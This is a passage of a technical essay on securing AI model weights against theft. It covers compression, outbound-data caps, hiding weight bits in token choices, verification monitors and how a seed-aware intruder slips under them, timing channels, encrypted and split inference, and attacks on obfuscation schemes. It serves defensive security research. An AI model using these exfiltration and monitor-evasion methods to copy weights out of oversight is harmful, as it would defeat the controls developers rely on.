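The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker and comes from Llama-3-70B, whose weights changed little even at 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test what the compressed model could still do. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, the 2024 version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, went no higher than 16-fold. A cautious developer should still plan for 100-fold, since a state could have a better method than the published one.

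All these compression factors are calculated from 16 bits per weight, but many models now use fewer. Kimi K3 averages about 4.25 bits in its compressed layers, so reducing those layers to 1.15 bits would be less than 4-fold compression. If the 2-terabyte file were already in Kimi K3's format, the theft would take about 540 days instead of 125.

### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. The first was to train a model so that its weights had fewer of the regular patterns that compression relies on. This made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress.

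The second was to keep changing the weights while the thief was copying them. Part of each layer uses only the product of two matrices. A developer can multiply one of them by a third matrix and the other by the third matrix's inverse, which changes both but leaves their product the same. Pieces stolen on different days then no longer fit together. But the thief can use the unchanging product to convert the pieces to a common form. In a test on one layer, Brown and colleagues recovered something usable after a few dozen training steps, though rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder.

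The third was a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. It contains a 128-bit message recording where and when the developer made that copy. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3% of the pattern's bits were wrong, few enough for error correction to recover the whole message.

The watermark was the most successful of the three, but it does not slow a theft. It helps only once the developer has obtained a suspicious copy of the weights and can check it for the hidden message. The message may then show which site leaked the weights and help in a lawsuit, so it could deter a customer. It is less likely to deter a state, which can run the model in its own data centre without showing anyone the weights.

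Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark. Rebuilding their compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model also took about 800 times as much training as the watermark test, so a thief might accidentally damage the watermark while rebuilding a stolen model.

### A busy service uses up the allowance

A cap of 1 gigabyte a day may suit a company that uses its best model internally, as the SL5 draft assumes. A public chatbot needs far more. Redwood Research cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is 600 gigabytes at six bytes a word. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the 2-terabyte model in just over three days, or in five hours if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

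Images and sound make this worse. Brown and colleagues imagine an attack on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what each one receives. Their assumptions lead to these times:

| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
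| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

If only text leaves the machines and the thief faces a 0.1% daily risk of discovery, compressing the weights raises the chance of a successful theft from 0.2% to 83%. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft even more than compression does. The developer can avoid this by generating images and speech on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights.

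The developer can also compress the text. Redwood Research proposes putting copies of a weaker model, whose theft would be acceptable, both inside and outside the protected area. After the strong model writes an answer, the inner copy calculates how predictable each word was. The server sends very short codes for predictable words and longer codes for unpredictable ones. The outer copy makes the same predictions, so it can turn the codes back into text.

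The essay's author hoped for 0.1 bits per token. A small experiment got below 1 bit, but the author thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. In the essay's example, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writes a short book for everyone on Earth. Together, the books would take up 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token and 100 terabytes, the full size of the weights, at 1 bit. If the model were only as big as Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, 10 terabytes would be enough to hold six copies of its weights.

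Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, went further by allowing the wording to change. They asked a model to rewrite its answer more briefly and then encoded the rewrite, which took up about 3% of the original answer's size. That would cut a daily allowance of 600 gigabytes to 18. A thief who could use the whole allowance would then need 111 days to take the 2-terabyte model, or a week if the weights were first compressed 16-fold.

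Another experiment sent only ten bits per answer, which for now is a poor substitute for the strong model's full answer. A small model outside writes an answer and ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model inside answers the questions. With Claude Haiku outside and Claude Opus inside, Haiku corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, depending on the test. Much of this improvement came from giving Haiku more time to think. On a set of school maths problems, Haiku corrected 23% with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On problems from a harder maths competition, it did better without Opus.

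### Looking for weights hidden in answers

A cap on outgoing data limits only its volume, so an intruder who controls the server can still hide parts of the weights in the model's answers. A language model often has several plausible next words, and the intruder can use the choice among them to encode bits of the weights. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary account receives it and decodes the bits.

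*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the model's choices on a second, trusted server. In a common method for choosing tokens, the first server gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers all come from one starting value, called the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have sent.

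Honest servers do not always produce identical outputs, because different chips and software round numbers differently. In the experiments, the check would accept more than one token at only about 2% of positions. If it would accept any of *a* tokens at a given position, the thief can hide at most log₂(*a*) bits there, which is one bit for two acceptable tokens and zero for one.

On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, this defense limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic and falsely flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens. If a service sends about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. That minimum assumes the thief uses the best possible method of hiding data in the answers, so a real thief would probably be slower. But a thief who first compressed the model 16-fold would have less data to send and might need only 13 days.

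Checking an answer takes much less computation than writing it, and the company can check a random sample. It must keep intruders out of the second server and the log of answers, and prevent them from predicting which answers it will check. The method detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving, unless the company holds back each answer until it has passed.

False alarms are a practical problem even at a rate of 0.01%. Checking a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would produce about 25 million false alarms daily. The company needs a rule for deciding when many small signs add up to an attack.

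Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer such a rule. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + *λ* × (*x* − *q*)

Here *x* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets *λ*, the strength of its reaction, using only earlier answers. On honest traffic the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in *q*, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This holds only while the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those used to estimate *q*.

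Tests of the monitor covered four models, with 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers for each attack. The monitor raised no alarms on honest runs and always caught an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could hide bits only where two tokens were almost tied, so that each change looked like a rounding error. The monitor still caught this attack every time on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.03 bits per token.

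For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. This flagged at least 98% of the honest runs and never caught the intruder who lacked the seed. The 2025 study had left each company to decide when to raise an alarm, so these results are stronger evidence against raising one at the first dangerous token than against repeating the draw.

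At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of text a day could hide almost 1 gigabyte of weights, the same rate as in the first example. But the accomplice would need to see every answer to collect it all. Someone who received only 0.2% of the traffic would get about 2 megabytes a day and need more than 170 years to collect 125 gigabytes. Limiting how much each customer can receive and looking for linked accounts could therefore protect the weights as much as a better detector.

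### Keys, doors and landlords

Small secrets can pass under any practical cap. For example, the 256-bit key to an encrypted copy of the weights would fit into about 8,500 tokens at 0.03 bits per token, or just 30 answers of the average length in the test.

A thief could obtain such a copy from one of SL5's encrypted drives while a courier is taking it to another site. A developer could reduce the risk by using a new key for each journey and destroying that key on arrival. A thief who secretly copied the drive would have to obtain the key before the journey ended.

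Data can also leave in the timing of messages. If a service sends 100,000 messages a second and an intruder can signal one bit per message through slight delays, more than 1 gigabyte can leak each day. That would double the allowance in the first example without adding any bytes to the traffic. Redwood Research suggests protecting the computers that operate the outgoing cable and having several independent devices measure what passes through it.

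According to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights can leave a data centre only through its internet connection or by physical removal, for example on a hard drive. One person with a 2-terabyte drive could carry out in a minute what would take 2,000 days to send under the cap. Redwood Research therefore imagines a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five who watch one another and guards search everyone on the way out. The essay mentions that even then, a small robot hidden during construction might drill its way out with the data.

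An intruder who controls the servers may not need to remove the weights, because they could use the model where it is until someone notices. A cap on outbound data also does not prevent distillation from the model's ordinary answers.

All of this assumes that the developer controls the building. An outbound limit works against a remote intruder or a doctored chip because these attackers may control the computers but not the building or its network cable. A customer who owns the premises can replace the rate limiter with an ordinary cable, or unplug the drives and take them away. The developer could put the limiter in a sealed module with the weights, but it would protect them only until someone opened the seal. An outbound limit doesn't help with a captured drone, because the enemy already has the hardware that holds the weights and only has to read them.

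## Can a machine run a model without ever holding readable weights?

Every defence described so far leaves readable weights somewhere, even if only inside a sealed chip. Cryptographic methods can avoid this by letting a machine run a model while everything it stores looks random to its owner. In principle they work for any neural network, but they are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and many published systems protect the user's prompt while leaving the weights readable.

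### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret key is 100,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the developer adds a random multiple of 100, which acts as noise, and then a random multiple of the key:

| Number | With noise | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 3 | 103 | 700,124 |
| Input 4 | 204 | 200,210 |
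| Weight 2 | 302 | 500,317 |
| Input 5 | 105 | 300,114 |

The untrusted machine sees only the last column. It calculates

700,124 × 200,210 + 500,317 × 300,114 = 290,323,962,178

Whoever has the key divides this by 100,003, which leaves a remainder of 52,722, and keeps the last two digits. The result is 22, which is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. The machine has computed one small step of a neural network without holding the weights, the inputs or the answer in readable form.

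Numbers this small would be easy to crack, but the example shows why the method is slow. The noisy values started at 302 or less and grew to 52,722. Another multiplication would make them larger than the key and the answer wrong, so real schemes regularly refresh their encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping.

*A Privacy-Preserving UAV-Assisted Secure Wireless Communication and Computing System* (2026) describes a drone network that encrypts both the inputs and the weights for its calculations. Designers of encrypted language models usually encrypt only the inputs. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than the other operations, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Most designers are also trying to protect a user's data from a cloud company, which may already own the model. *FHEON*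 (2025) presents a toolkit for encrypted neural networks that keeps the weights readable on the server, and mentions encrypting them only as a possible extension.

A developer who encrypts the weights also has to keep the key, because a customer who had it could decrypt them. The customer's machine then has to send every encrypted answer to the developer for decryption. The customer could send an encrypted weight and call it an answer, so the developer would need proof that the machine had run the model correctly before decrypting anything.

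### Splitting each weight between two machines

Secure multi-party computation divides every secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to different machines. In this example, all sums wrap round at 100, so 58 and 45 add up to 3:

| | Machine A | Machine B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 58 | 45 | 3 |
| Input | 91 | 13 | 4 |
| Random number *a* | 30 | 77 | 7 |
| Random number *b* | 65 | 55 | 20 |
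| Product *a* × *b* | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The last three rows come from a preparation stage and serve for a single multiplication. The machines then multiply the weight by the input as follows:

1. They jointly calculate the weight minus *a*, which is 96, and the input minus *b*, which is 84. Both machines may see these results, because *a* and *b* are random and unknown to either of them.
2. Machine A calculates 12 + 96 × 65 + 84 × 30 + 96 × 84, which wraps round to 36.
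3. Machine B calculates 28 + 96 × 55 + 84 × 77, which wraps round to 76.
4. The two results add up to 12, which is 3 × 4.

Neither machine has held the 3 or the 4. They can keep the answer in shares and use it in the next layer. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses this method, where the user's side holds one share and the model's provider holds the other.

The protection fails if the two machines pool their shares, since adding 58 and 45 is enough to recover the weight. Their operators must therefore not collude, and no single intruder must be able to compromise both. A customer who owned both machines could read every weight. Whoever prepares the random numbers knows *a*, and could work out the weight if they also saw the 96. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) states the usual assumptions: two servers that do not collude, at most one of them corrupted, and a trusted dealer for the preparation. By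 default it treats the weights as public, but its method also works with shared weights.

Another common assumption is that the attacker follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what passes through the machine. This is less suited to compromised hardware, because someone who has taken over a server may well break the protocol. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. Of these, 55 make this assumption, and only four clearly allow for an attacker who breaks the protocol.

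### Whose secrets do these systems keep?

Das and colleagues report that 49 of the 62 systems protect both the user's input and the model, but protecting the model normally means hiding the weights from the user. The provider's own server can still read them, and so can a thief who breaks into it. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, every such mechanism it covers also requires the provider to run the protocol, so a developer can't ship the model to a customer and have no further involvement.

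The fastest recent results for homomorphic encryption do not hide the weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of 128 private tokens with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 cards. The weights enter its calculation as readable constants. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and states that it does not protect the server's weights.

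Those times cover only reading the prompt. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) also generated the answer under encryption, so the user can send a prompt and go offline until the answer is ready. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and again the aim was to hide the prompt. On one H100, the prompt step took 77 minutes and each new token took about nine minutes, so a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours in total.

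Multi-party systems do better on weights. In PUMA, three servers hold shares of the model, and no single server can read it. BumbleBee and SIGMA divide the work between a provider, which knows the weights, and a user, who does not. SIGMA also needs a dealer. The times for these three come from Das and colleagues:

| System and model size | Measured time | Who can read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
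| TurboFHE, 8 billion | 94.5 seconds for a 128-token prompt | The server's operator |
| Fan and colleagues, 8 billion | 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt | The server's operator |
| SIGMA, 7 to 13 billion | 23–38 seconds per token, without preparation | The provider's side |
| PUMA, 7 billion | 164 seconds per token | No single server, but colluding servers can |
| BumbleBee, 7 billion | 832 seconds per token | The provider's server |

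An ordinary server runs a 70-billion-parameter model at tens of milliseconds per token. Das and colleagues project that a model of that size would take about two minutes per token with SIGMA's method, 27 minutes with PUMA's and more than two hours with BumbleBee's. They put the overall gap at three to five orders of magnitude. These are extrapolations, and FuseFSS has since run 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, but that barely narrows the gap. The largest model in the review that had been run with full conventional protection had 13 billion parameters. That record dates from 2024, and Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large.

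Communication may be an even harder limit. BumbleBee exchanges 5.6 gigabytes for each token, so a building with the 1-gigabyte daily cap from the previous section would need more than five days to produce one token. SIGMA's method would need about 1.4 terabytes of single-use preparation data per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly the size of Kimi K3's weights.

Narrower designs can be much faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) processes a stretch of DNA with a specialised language model in 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without protection. The user's own computer handles the steps that are awkward to encrypt. This suits a patient who wants to keep a genome private, but it can expose the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system in which the user sees all the intermediate values at these steps, and acknowledges that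 a determined user could extract the model.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose one step of the model multiplies its inputs *X* by a weight matrix *W* to give *Y*. A user who sees both *X* and *Y* for enough independent inputs can calculate

*W* = *X*⁻¹ × *Y*

An attacker who can read the values entering and leaving a layer 4,096 numbers wide can work out its weights from 4,096 tokens, apart from rounding errors. A system that hides the weights therefore has to hide these intermediate values too.

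### Leaving the heavy work to an untrusted GPU

A cheaper design uses a TEE in the main processor for the secrets and an ordinary, untrusted accelerator for the heavy arithmetic. Designers mainly intend it for phones and other devices whose accelerators have no protected mode.

Early versions kept a few sensitive layers inside the TEE and left the rest readable. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) consider this approach flawed because it protects only part of the model and uses the accelerator poorly. Later designs disguise all the large weight matrices. The TEE gives the accelerator a transformed matrix, receives the product, and reverses the transformation.

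The obvious way to disguise a layer's weights *W* is to add a completely random matrix *R*. The accelerator multiplies the layer's input *X* by *W* + *R*, and the TEE subtracts *X* × *R* from the result. This would hide the weights well, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that calculating *X* × *R* takes the TEE as long as calculating *X* × *W*, so using the accelerator saves the TEE no time. Designers therefore choose disguises with a simple structure that the TEE can undo quickly, but attackers can look for that structure.

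ArrowCloak, published in 2025, is a good example. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow, *wᵢ*, and shows the accelerator

*pᵢ* × *wᵢ* + *qᵢ* × *v*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers and *v* is a secret arrow that all the columns share. It then shuffles the columns. ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing this was as hard as a well-known cryptographic problem.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found errors in that argument and then broke the scheme. Because every column contains some of the same *v*, a standard matrix calculation can find the direction of *v* and remove it. They then compared the columns with those of the public model the developer had started from, which revealed the original order. In six tests they matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer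 as the originals 94–99.5% of the time, and the attack required no queries to the protected model.

Using more secret arrows makes the model harder to rebuild but requires more computation in the TEE. With 64 arrows, a rebuilt sentiment classifier agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, about the same as guessing between two answers. That model's square layers are only 768 numbers wide, so undoing 512 arrows would take the TEE about a third more multiplications than running such a layer itself.

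Zhou and colleagues showed that several other published schemes share a related weakness, because their disguises leave the direction of each column largely intact. Some designers change the secret transformation every few rounds to protect it, but the researchers' attack exploits this by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows. It withstood their attack, but they tested it only against the attack's existing form and do not claim that it is secure in general.

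Both attacks need the public model that the secret one was derived from. A frontier model trained from scratch may have no such public model, so it would be harder to attack this way. Saini and colleagues developed an attack that doesn't need one. It targets TransLinkGuard, a design in which the TEE adds noise to hide the values it sends to the accelerator. Calculating the effect of fresh noise would again be too slow, so the TEE prepares a few noise patterns in advance and mixes them in random proportions. These mixtures cover only a small range of the possible noise, so an attacker who watches enough messages can identify that range, filter out the noise and recover the secret order of the weights.

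The attack took about six minutes for one layer of Llama-3-8B. The model has 32 layers, so attacking them one at a time would take just over three hours. Saini and colleagues found that the method also scales to a 405-billion-parameter model. They assumed a perfect TEE, so better hardware would have prevented the attack only if it were fast enough to use fresh noise every time.

Some split designs solve a different problem. *SpliTEE* (2026) hides prompts from the company that runs the server. Users can't get the weights only because they never have access to the machine.

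### CloakLM's scrambled memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM leaves the weights readable but shuffles their locations. It is designed to counter an attacker who can record PCIe bus traffic or dump an accelerator's memory from outside the server's software, for example through a neighbouring machine or a probe. The server's operating system, drivers and serving software must not be compromised.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte blocks, and can reshuffle the blocks while the model runs. It also fills idle time on the PCIe bus with dummy traffic. Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from an unprotected server's memory dump in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In a simulated attack on the bus, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy of a binary classifier from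 about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The performance overhead is small. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in the model's answers when they reshuffled about once every thousand steps. The dummy traffic adds roughly a second of loading time per gigabyte. It also slows a thief copying memory over the bus, but copying 48 gigabytes still takes only a little over eight minutes, up from 45 seconds.

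The 64-megabyte result depends on the thief using a crude attack. That much memory is 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, and the simulated thief tried one order after another until the model gave a correct answer. A better attack would examine the blocks' contents. Each block holds about a million unencrypted weights, and the thief would have only 496 pairs to check for signs that two blocks belong together. If the model descended from a public one, the thief could compare each block with the public version. Jain and colleagues did not test attacks that use the blocks' contents.

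CloakLM seems worth using against a snooping tenant in a rented data centre, since it adds so little overhead. It does nothing against a customer who owns the server, because that customer can read the list of where each block is.

### Can a program hide its own contents?

Obfuscation would be the most convenient solution. A developer would turn the model into a program that anyone could run on any computer but nobody could understand. In the ideal version, someone who has the program's code can learn only what they could learn by running it.

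In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof constructs a program that gives itself away. In simplified form, it contains two long secret numbers, α and β, and behaves as follows:

- Given α, it returns β. Given any other number, it returns zero.
- Given another program, it runs that program on α. If the result is β, it reveals a secret.

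Someone who can only send questions to this program has almost no chance of guessing α, or of writing another program that returns β when it receives α. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself, which does return β when it receives α, so the program reveals the secret. No obfuscator can prevent this without changing what the program does.

The proof concerns specially built programs, and some useful programs can be obfuscated, such as one that only checks a password. The proof also leaves open a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this for all programs under well-studied assumptions. The known constructions are far too slow for a neural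 network of any useful size, and the weaker guarantee does not by itself ensure that the weights stay hidden.

A thief could copy even a perfectly obfuscated program and run it anywhere without understanding it. The obfuscation might still stop the thief from removing the model's safety training, which normally requires changing the weights.

Software companies have tried for years to hide secrets much smaller than model weights. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues published a version of AES, the standard encryption method, meant to hide its key from the owner of the computer running it. Three other researchers found a practical way to extract the key in 2004. In a 2017 contest, designers submitted 94 programs with hidden AES keys, and attackers broke every one, the most durable after 28 days. Companies still use such software to protect films and payment apps because they can replace the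 keys and the program before a break does too much harm, but a developer can't limit the harm from leaked weights that way.

Quantum physics could in theory prevent copying. In 2009 Scott Aaronson proposed storing a program as a quantum state, which its owner could run but not duplicate. This would require quantum computers far beyond any that exist. Another serious obstacle for language models is that the method works only for functions that nobody can learn from their outputs. Otherwise, the owner could run the program enough times to write an ordinary copy.

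### What the answers reveal

Each answer a model gives contains a little information about the model, and in some cases this information is enough to calculate actual weights. A language model produces a score for each possible next word, and some companies used to let customers obtain these scores. The list of scores is the product of the model's last weight matrix and a much shorter list of internal values. If the internal list has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 underlying patterns, even if a customer collects many thousands of lists. The customer can use those patterns to calculate the model's width and, up to a change of coordinates, its last matrix.

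In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models from the models' answers, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method doesn't reach the deeper layers, and nobody has publicly recovered all the weights of a large language model from its answers.

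Distillation produces a new model, with different weights and often a different architecture, that can do many of the same things. Preventing all weight theft would protect only the original weights, so the developer could still lose much of its commercial advantage to distillation.

How much of a model's ability distillation recovers depends on the student model and the answers available. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but gained little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek got much better results by distilling its own R1 model. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's step-by-step reasoning, to train a student with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest, and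 the student solved 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained the same student by trial and error, without R1's answers, the student solved 47%.

The student did less well on difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. DeepSeek also had advantages an outsider would lack. It could see all of R1's reasoning, which companies with closed models often hide or shorten, and it could choose which answers to keep. However, today's student models are much stronger than those of early 2025 and probably learn more from the same answers.

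The US accusations of distillation against six Chinese companies do not establish how much of those companies' progress came from American models. Companies that copy answers also do their own research and training, and either the copying or their own work could explain a small gap between their models and the American ones.

The answers needed for distillation also fit easily under an outbound limit. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, 800,000 examples total 8 gigabytes, which an attacker could send out in eight days under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day.

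If the secure weight module proposed by Gekker and colleagues returned only the chosen words, without their scores, it would block Carlini's attack in its original form. Hiding the model's reasoning would make distillation less efficient. The module could also limit its output speed. At 20 tokens a second, it would take more than three years to produce 800,000 examples of 2,500 tokens each.

But a customer with 100 such modules could collect the same examples in 12 days, and a module that slow would be of little use to a busy company. The customer can also record every answer on its own premises without the developer knowing. A developer can reduce what each answer reveals and how many answers each customer receives, but it could prevent distillation entirely only by stopping the model from giving useful answers.
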